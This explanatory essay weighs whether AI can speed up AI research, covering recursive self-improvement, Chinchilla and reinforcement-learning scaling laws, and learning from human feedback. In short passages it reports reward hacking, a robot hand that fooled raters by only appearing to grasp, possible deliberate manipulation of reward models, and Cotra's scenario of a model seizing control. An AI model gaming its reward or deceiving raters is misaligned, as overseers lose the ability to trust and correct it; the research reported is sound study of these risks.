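# Whether AI can speed up progress in computing and AI through scaling and human feedback

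## The argument that AI could speed up computing and AI

AI research and development is the work of designing, building, training and testing new AI systems, including the code and infrastructure that this work needs. Until the early 2020s, people did nearly all of it. Since then, AI companies have handed a growing share to their own models. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor) that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This could create a feedback loop in which more capable models do more research, which can then produce even more capable models. People were asking whether such a loop would speed up AI progress, and for how long, well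 before these models existed.

### How a model comes about

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that a training program adjusts little by little to improve the outputs. Language models are trained in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts what comes next in enormous amounts of text, and after each prediction the program adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation more likely. The model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming this way, but it only continues text and has no particular tendency to answer a question or finish a job. Post-training supplies that tendency. Engineers typically give the model examples of good work to imitate, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt earns a score, and the program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

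In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from people who compare outputs and pick the better one. Because people are slow and expensive, companies often train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer, and use it for most of the scoring. For some tasks, an automatic check can replace human judgement, such as whether a program passes its tests, and the resulting score is called a verifiable reward. Some research tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster, can be checked this way, but others, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, depend on somebody's opinion, at least until the results come in.

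Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a given level of performance requires. Multiplying the two gives effective compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training compute needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700. With the methods of 2026, one unit of compute therefore does what 700 units would have done in 2019. If a company also uses 100 times as much compute as the original GPT-2 run (an invented figure), its effective compute is 100 × 700, or 70,000, times that of the original run.

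The factor of 700 amounts to roughly a doubling every nine months. But it comes from one small, old benchmark, and Cunningham and colleagues add that a fuller account would cover what models can do with their training and whether the savings differ between small and large models.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument fits into four premises:

1. Larger models, trained with human feedback and other scores, become able to do research work on AI and on chips.
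2. Companies can run many copies of such models, which adds to the research workforce much faster than hiring could.
3. A larger research workforce finds better algorithms and chip designs sooner.
4. Better algorithms and chips raise the effective compute of the next models, which makes those models more capable, including at research.

If all four hold, the next generation of models arrives earlier than it otherwise would. The generation after that should arrive earlier still, provided the gains do not shrink too much.

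Much depends on what "research work" covers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides it between the two main jobs at AI companies. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor runs for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide how to divide up the computers. At the time of the workshop, AI appeared to be most useful for the engineering. A year later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) made a similar distinction. It reported that the company's model Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to choose.

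One objection is that choosing the goals drives progress. Anthropic replies that field-changing ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That seems a fair description of much day-to-day work, but it leaves open how far such work would carry the field if big ideas stayed as rare as they are now. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce the judgement that AI still lacks in choosing goals.

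The later premises also have weak points. Copies of a model need chips to run on, and they need experiment compute, the computing power used to test research ideas. Ten thousand extra researchers sharing the same machines might spend most of their time waiting to use them. Ideas may also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and better algorithms may improve a model's abilities less if good training data runs short. Cunningham and colleagues treat all of these as ways the loop could weaken, even if AI could do every research task.

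### From Good to Cotra

The best-known early version of this argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a computer scientist and contemporary of Alan Turing. (Some writers date the paper to 1964, when Good finished amending it, according to his note in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.) Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

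Good's argument assumes a machine that already beats people at everything, and does not involve scaling or human feedback. Such a machine could design better machines almost by definition, but an intelligence explosion does not follow as directly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If the difficulty grows faster than the designers' ability, progress slows down even with ultraintelligent designers. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, Good also thought it more probable than not that such a machine would appear within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

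In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Holden Karnofsky described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, which is one AI system, or a collection of them, able to do all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. This is a weaker requirement than Good's, because PASTA would not have to surpass people at anything else. Karnofsky also sketched how training could produce it. An AI might play a game whose moves include downloading papers and designing experiments, while a panel of human judges rates how quickly its work advances science. He called this version wildly impractical and expected something more piecemeal, with different AIs trained for different research roles, others trained to judge whether a paper is original or contains errors, and "manager" AIs to allocate the work. The AI judges have much the same function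 as a reward model.

Once PASTA existed, it could come up with ways to make more and better PASTA systems, which would have more ideas in turn. Karnofsky said explicitly that this loop did not apply to the AI of 2021. Computers already contributed to innovation, but they could not do everything needed to have new ideas and copy themselves more efficiently, so the slowly growing number of human researchers determined how fast innovation went.

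A year later, Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra gave a concrete example of the training method in the essay *Without specific countermeasures* (2022). Cotra imagined a company that trains a single model, "Alex", by "human feedback on diverse tasks". Alex first learns to predict what comes next in many kinds of data, then to imitate what a person would do at a computer. It then goes through reinforcement learning on a wide range of hard tasks, such as mathematics puzzles, games, software and business advice. The rewards come from human judgement where automatic scoring is inadequate. Cotra stressed that all these techniques were already in use. Alex differed from existing models in the scale of the model and its data, and in the variety and difficulty of its tasks.

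The company then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work. Some improve computer hardware, so that the company can run more copies on a fixed budget. Some do machine-learning research, so that each copy needs less computation or thinks better. Others earn money to buy more hardware. All of this increases the number or ability of the copies, which then do more research.

Cotra assumed that the method would scale to frontier research, so her scenario is not evidence that it would. She did not defend the assumption there because the essay's purpose was to show why a model trained this way might seize control from people. She also described the story as simplified and said she mainly expected slower progress, more specialised models and years of learning on the job.

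Planned Obsolescence's *AIs accelerating AI research*, a later post from the period of GPT-4, is closer to what has happened since. In it, Cotra objected that the usual picture has only two phases: people do all the AI research, and then a superintelligence does all of it. She proposed a gradual handover in which researchers delegate what current models can do, which makes the next generation somewhat easier to build, and then delegate more to that generation. Programming languages and search engines also made researchers more productive, but people don't describe their effect as an explosion. Cotra answered that gains from AI could be broader and could keep growing with each jump in scale, a prediction that measurements can test.

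This is usually called recursive self-improvement, but the term has no settled meaning. AISI and Anthropic use it to mean full automation, in which an AI system develops its successor without people. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable. Other definitions require only a feedback loop and, as Cunningham and colleagues remark, could apply to almost any technology in history.

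### Three routes back to better AI

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a 2025 note from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes the ways AI's work could improve AI, some of which produce results much sooner than others.

Better software brings the earliest gains because factories don't have to change anything. It includes training algorithms, methods for producing training data, and ways to get more out of a finished model when it runs. Improvements to how a finished model runs can reach every copy almost at once, while a new training method has to wait for experiments and the next training run.

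Improvements in chip design take longer to help an AI company than improvements in software. The design work happens on computers, much like software research, but the company can't benefit from a new design until a manufacturer has made the chips and somebody has installed them.

Producing more chips is even slower, because it takes new factories, machines and physical labour. Money drives this route as much as research does. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human knowledge worker. It might bring in $20 or even $200 an hour, and the revenue would pay for more chips, which companies could use to train better models and run more copies. This can begin on a small scale before AI does any research, since companies can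 buy chips with customers' payments.

Software is the quickest route, but Forethought considers it the least likely to keep accelerating. Assuming that AI had taken over the work and nothing like regulation held it back, Forethought put the chance of sustained acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are rough judgements, but they suggest that whether software progress speeds up quickly is a separate question from whether the acceleration lasts.

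### What would count as evidence

People who discuss the argument often conflate three claims: that AI helps researchers, that AI progress has become faster as a result, and that the speed-up can sustain itself. Evidence for one can be weak evidence for the next.

The benefit of AI can be measured as uplift, which is how many times faster a person or team works with AI than without it. The cleanest test gives comparable tasks to people with and without AI and compares their times. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, measure what a model can do alone. Toner and colleagues value them because the results are reproducible and because abilities appear in them before companies put those abilities to use, but test conditions differ from working conditions. Company records come from real work, but they lag behind what the models can do, and outsiders see only what companies publish.

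Making some tasks much faster can make the whole project only a little faster. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, half spent coding and half spent waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 55 hours, so the team works about 1.8 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts that do not speed up come to dominate the total time. To find out whether AI progress has become faster, researchers therefore need to measure progress itself, for example through capability trends or the growth of algorithmic efficiency.

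Progress can also speed up without any help from AI, because investors put in more money and more people join the field, as Planned Obsolescence notes. Separating these causes from AI's contribution requires figures on staff, computing power and the share of technical advances that AI produced. Cunningham and colleagues list that share, along with the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies, among the biggest unknowns.

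Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps getting faster without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. If AI doubled the speed of research and the speed then stayed there, progress would be faster but not accelerating. Trials and surveys alone cannot settle a claim of self-sustaining acceleration, because it concerns what happens over many rounds of the loop. Testing it requires estimates of how much new progress each addition to research effort produces, and an economic model to combine them. Cunningham and colleagues made a tentative calculation of this sort and found that the current loops are too weak to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger.

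Forecasts and expert judgement fill some of the gap, but the experts disagree. Toner and colleagues found that some participants expected automation to compound into an explosion of capabilities. Others expected a plateau because returns would run out, some tasks would be hard to automate, or progress would keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do. Both groups could fit the same evidence to their views. For example, models in 2025 had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take that as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software tools and predict that the problem would soon go away.

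## Training experiments on larger models

The argument's first premise is that larger models become able to do research. Researchers study the effects of size by training models of many sizes and comparing their loss, which measures their error at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like", and the researcher looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", takes the natural logarithm and drops the minus sign. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. The loss is the average of these numbers over a large sample of text, so lower is better.

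### The Chinchilla experiments

The largest training runs are too expensive to repeat until the settings are right, so researchers train many smaller models, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate. The fitted formula, called a scaling law, predicts a model's loss from its size, amount of training data or training compute.

The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to find the best way to split a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter, or adjustable number in the network, so on the same budget a model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

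In one version of the experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes on each. At every budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too little capacity and the largest had seen too little text. The best model size and the best amount of text both grew roughly with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute calls for about ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to a training setting that Kaplan's group had kept the same in every run, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

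Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their prediction on a much larger model. Gopher, an existing model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Using the same amount of compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. This is good evidence for the extrapolation, since the largest models used to fit the curve had less than a quarter of Chinchilla's parameters. However, as they acknowledge, the evidence comes from only one pair of large runs.

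They summarised the results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for a finite model: A sets how large it is, and a sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B and b do the same for finite data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Starting from Chinchilla and multiplying both size and data by ten, which takes 100 times the compute, gives:

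| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

The total falls by only about 6%, but the part that training can reduce falls by half. Halving that part again would take roughly another hundredfold increase in compute.

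These constants turned out to be somewhat wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula to them. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded the constants too coarsely. Taken literally, the published formula recommends about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected formula recommends about 20 and changes the result of the example above from 1.97 to 1.89. The recommendation to scale size and data together still holds, but the correction leaves less loss to remove.

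The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects to run a model billions of times might prefer a smaller one trained on more text, because each answer then costs less.

### From loss to ability

A fall in loss of 0.12 from a hundredfold increase in compute can reflect a large gain in ability, because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in a hundred is a real decision, such as the next move in a proof, and a better model raises the probability of the right choice from 10% to 90%. If nothing else changes, the average loss falls by only 0.022. But the better model completes a task with ten such decisions about one time in three, while the first model would almost never complete it.

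The real cases are less tidy but look similar. By the published formula, Gopher and Chinchilla differ by about 0.06 in loss, and their MMLU scores differ by 7.6 percentage points. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the losses of the company's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 at the point where models began resolving open mathematics problems. (Because the test text differs, these numbers don't belong on the same scale as Chinchilla's.)

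The averaging also makes loss a poor guide to any particular ability. A lower loss could mean that the model got better at proofs or at remembering place names. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, remark that developers could surely build an extremely capable model without using the letter "Z". Such a model would be worse at predicting ordinary text, but this would have little to do with its ability. A scaling law can predict how far the loss will fall, but people have to discover afterwards what the new model can do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which of OpenAI's loss figures.

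A more basic problem is that developers measure this loss after pre-training, before reinforcement learning has changed what the model does. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists some of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, so it would rank above o3 by that measure, but it scored only 137.

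In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same pre-training loss still improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, 52% as fast as the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. Neither index measures research ability directly, so tests of research work itself are needed to show whether larger, more capable models can do research.

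### Scaling reinforcement learning

Pre-training experiments had produced usable scaling laws by 2020. Comparable laws for reinforcement learning on language models came much later, although developers were quickly increasing the compute they used for it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning in o3 as in its predecessor, o1.

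Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) looking for a law. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems with checkable answers, so the score was a verifiable reward. They set aside 1,000 problems and tracked how often the model solved them. The success rate cannot exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve that flattens out:

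R = S + (T − S) / (1 + (M/C)^k)

R is the success rate after training compute C, S is the starting rate and T is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. For example, if S is 20%, T is 60% and k is 1, the model reaches 40% at M, 50% at three times M and 56% at nine times M.

In the main test, researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The results followed the prediction closely. Researchers can therefore judge a training method from the early part of a run, which reduces the compute an experiment needs. The curve also helps them avoid the common mistake of choosing a method on its early results alone, since some methods that looked better at first fell behind with more compute.

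The ceiling depended on the method as well as the model. In one comparison, calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Once Khatri and colleagues had combined the best choices, undoing any one of them mostly slowed learning and barely moved the ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also reports that larger models consistently did better for the same compute, based on training models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and running each setup three times. Pre-training a bigger model and giving it more reinforcement learning therefore seem to complement each other, at least in mathematics.

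It is less clear how far such laws extend. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch in two video-game environments, Starpilot and Craftax, and checked their predictions at 10 and 100 times the compute. The games' scores did not extrapolate well, because an agent can improve for a long time before it reaches the next reward. Zheng and colleagues instead compared every pair of agents on the same game levels and converted the wins into Elo ratings, which are used in chess. Predictions of these ratings held up, with increases of about 240 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute.

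Even so, the best model size in Craftax did not grow smoothly with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary environments. This calls for serious caution in extrapolating to AI research, where rewards can come late and be hard to score. Khatri and colleagues found clean scaling curves when they trained on mathematics and code together, which is closer to research engineering than Craftax is. However, they tested mostly on problems resembling those in training, and did not establish whether the results generalise more widely.

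### Computation while answering

A trained model can also use more computation on each question. It can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or make several attempts and keep the best. If one attempt succeeds 10% of the time, 16 independent attempts include at least one success about 81% of the time. Extra attempts help only if a person or an automatic check can identify the good answer, which is easier for code than for a research plan.

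Khatri and colleagues compared training with reasoning limits of about 14,000 and 32,000 tokens per answer. The longer limit slowed learning at first because each attempt took more compute, but it raised the performance that training could eventually reach. The model with the longer limit eventually scored higher on both the held-out problems and a separate mathematics test. Because the experiment varied the limit during training, it measures the combined effect on training and answering, and does not show how much a finished model would gain from extra answering time alone.

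The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 has the same difficulty. The Rupture Brief reports that they share a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. o1 had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, so the gap reflects both the additional training and the longer reasoning. A company automating its research also faces a trade-off, because chips that let one copy of a model think longer can't be used to run other copies or test ideas.

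### Text, money and electricity

Scaling model size and training data together uses up text quickly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with 1 trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion would need 216 trillion, over 150 times what Chinchilla was trained on. A 2026 review by Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, concludes that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028.

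One reply is to make better use of the text. The Chinchilla experiments used less than one full pass through the data, so they don't show how much a model gains from training on the same text several times. Developers can also filter their data or use models to generate new training text. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that better data may explain most of the recent fall in the compute needed for a given ability. Its example is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT, and kept 97% of its capabilities with only 3% of the compute. But the most advanced model has no stronger model to learn from. The essay also warns that developers can tailor data to benchmarks, which raises scores more than usefulness.

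Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works without a stronger teacher. Chan and colleagues say that recent progress in mathematics and coding has come through this method. They think it suits AI research because an agent can change a training program and quickly see whether the change helped. In fields such as biology, feedback may require slow and expensive experiments. Useful problems can also run out. Khatri and colleagues reused a set of about 53,000 problems, but dropped any that the model already solved at least 90% of the time, because it had little left to learn from them. Training a model that keeps improving requires a supply of harder problems with reliable checks.

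So far the shortage of text has not stopped pre-training from improving. OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, Mowshowitz notes, and then dropped. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though the test set is small. The chart plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute, without which nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop came from larger runs and how much from better methods or data.

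Money limits scaling because each further step costs a multiple of the last. Chinchilla's successor in the table above needs 100 times the compute for a 6% lower loss, and Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are already deploying more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to improve models while it used little compute. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, it used only 3.75% as much compute as pre-training, by Khatri and colleagues' figures. A 27-fold increase would make the two stages equally expensive, and after that reinforcement learning couldn't keep growing tenfold per generation unless the whole budget grew almost as fast. More efficient algorithms get more out of the same budget, though some of their gains appear only at large scale.

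If chips get no more energy-efficient, 100 times the compute also takes 100 times the electricity. Better chips and algorithms reduce that, and a smaller model such as Chinchilla takes less energy to use. A company short of power can also spread a training run over more time. But large runs can already take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and a longer run delays the model that is supposed to speed up the next round of research.

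## Training experiments on human feedback

Making a model larger improves its predictions, but a model that only continues text is not much use as a research assistant. Developers make it much more useful by training it on people's judgements, at a small fraction of the cost of pre-training. The same method could produce a good researcher only if a person or program can tell good research from bad.

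### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a score, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Most people can recognise a scrambled egg, but few could define one in terms of the robot's sensor readings.

Human raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on its predictions. Raters kept comparing new clips during training, which prevented the agent from exploiting weaknesses in an outdated reward model. With at most five hours of a person's time per task, the agents learned most of the tasks without access to the real score. A simulated robot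 learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback.

People judged less than 1% of what the agent did. The reward model gives each clip a score r and turns the scores of two clips, A and B, into a probability that a rater would prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible.

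When a model learns from people's comparisons, they only have to recognise good work, so the model could in principle do better than anyone who rates it. If it learned purely by imitation, its teachers' skill would limit it.

### How InstructGPT learned from raters

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters. They called the result InstructGPT. The training had three steps:

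1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from these.
3. The language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

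In the third step, a model can drift towards odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from each score:

Score = r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here r is the reward model's score, p_new is the probability the model now gives to the answer, and p_old is the probability it gave to it after the first step. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 100 times as likely. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the penalty is 0.46 and a reward of 1 counts as 0.54.

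Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included a few solved examples. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation to train (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day). The further training that produced the largest InstructGPT took 60, about 1.6% as much.

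These raters mostly judged everyday work. According to Ouyang and colleagues, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts. The experiment is strong evidence that feedback makes a model do what people ask, but it provides little evidence about research.

### Converting feedback into compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for comparing such improvements with increases in scale, the compute-equivalent gain. Researchers measure how well a model performs with the improvement, estimate how much training compute an unimproved model would need to do equally well, and divide that by the training compute actually used. If a model with feedback matches one without it that had five times as much pre-training compute, the gain is 5.

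In one experiment, people checked each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems. A second model learned to predict their verdicts and used its predictions to choose among new solutions. The success rate was 8 percentage points higher than with a version that had learned only from final answers. In the same experiment, a model with about 200 times as much pre-training compute scored 20 points higher. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, 8 points correspond to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute. The extra computation was negligible, but people had labelled 800,000 steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours even at five seconds each.

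For InstructGPT, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 3,900. Training the model to imitate demonstrations raised raters' preference for its outputs more than a 30-fold increase in model size would have, and reinforcement learning then added more than a further 130-fold increase would have. They called the 3,900 figure overly optimistic because it was based on rater preference, which the training optimised. They estimated a gain of over 130 on three language benchmarks and found none on many others.

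Even the figure of 130 should be read with caution. One of the three benchmarks behind it was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Davidson and colleagues count the small InstructGPT as better on it than the full GPT-3, but Ouyang and colleagues found the small InstructGPT slightly worse than an ordinary GPT-3 of the same size. If both comparisons used the same version and scoring, the small GPT-3 also beat the large one, and the apparent gain would mostly reflect a benchmark on which size does not help. Davidson and colleagues warn generally that a compute-equivalent gain can be enormous simply because extra compute achieves so little.

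Feedback still yields large gains for little compute. Most of the techniques in their review improved models more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the additional training typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original run. A company can apply these techniques to every new model, and larger models often benefit more. But extra pre-training usually helps with many kinds of task, while feedback mostly improves what the raters judge. InstructGPT, for example, did not gain the knowledge that 3,900 times as much pre-training might have given it.

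A cheap multiplier also doesn't by itself make progress accelerate, because once every model gets the same feedback training, that technique gives the next generation no further gain over its predecessor. Davidson and colleagues expect researchers to keep finding new techniques, but they suspect that techniques aimed at the same task overlap, so their separate gains cannot simply be multiplied.

### Too much of a good reward

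A reward model is trained on a limited set of comparisons, so it only approximates raters' preferences. As the language model trains against it, a growing share of the improvement in the reward model's score comes from answers that it overrates. Measuring this with real people would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true scores. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised answers against the small models and measured how the true score changed.

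The true score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. When they generated many answers and kept the one that the small model rated highest, the true score followed a simple curve:

R = d × (α − βd)

R is the improvement in the true score, and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original behaviour, calculated as the square root of the average log-ratio in InstructGPT's penalty. The constant α sets the initial benefit, and β sets the damage from over-optimisation. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.1 for β, the improvement peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and falls to zero when d is 10. For reinforcement learning, the logarithm of d replaces d inside the brackets, so the decline is more gradual.

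Gao and colleagues chose the curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt and correctly predicted the results with 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. Penalising drift did not raise the peak in their set-up and worked much like stopping the training early, although they thought this might depend on the settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

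Collecting more ratings helps surprisingly little. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the improvement that a set of comparisons can support. The limit grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 1,000 to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

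That limit applies when the pairs of answers to compare are chosen without knowing which answers are good. A developer can instead collect new ratings on each improved version of the model, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. Gao and colleagues calculated that this should reduce the damage, but did not test it. They also warned that their curves might not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

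### Work that raters cannot judge

In these experiments a model supplied the true score, which was right by definition. Human raters are less dependable. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues generally told them to skip examples that required expertise they lacked. Gao and colleagues point out that raters can also choose work that only looks right. In an early demonstration of learning from human feedback, a robotic hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

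Rating time is another problem. At four seconds per comparison, one person can make 900 in an hour. If judging a pair of research reports took two hours, 900 comparisons would take 1,800 hours, roughly a working year, and the raters would have to be researchers.

Rating research judgement can also mean waiting for results. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a paper from Meta, describes checking research plans by experiment as slow and expensive. Slow checks hamper software engineering too. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek says its model had not improved much in that area because long evaluation times had kept it from doing much large-scale reinforcement learning there.

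### Models and checklists as judges

One way to reduce the need for human raters is to have a model do the rating. To train R1 to be helpful, DeepSeek used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare pairs of answers. It ran each comparison four times, shuffling the order of the answers in case the model favoured the first one. It kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality, and balanced the lengths to avoid favouring longer answers. DeepSeek then trained a reward model on the resulting 66,000 pairs.

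Using an AI judge instead of human raters removes most of the cost of rating, but the judge's systematic mistakes can end up in the reward model. DeepSeek found that prolonged training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns higher scores without doing better work.

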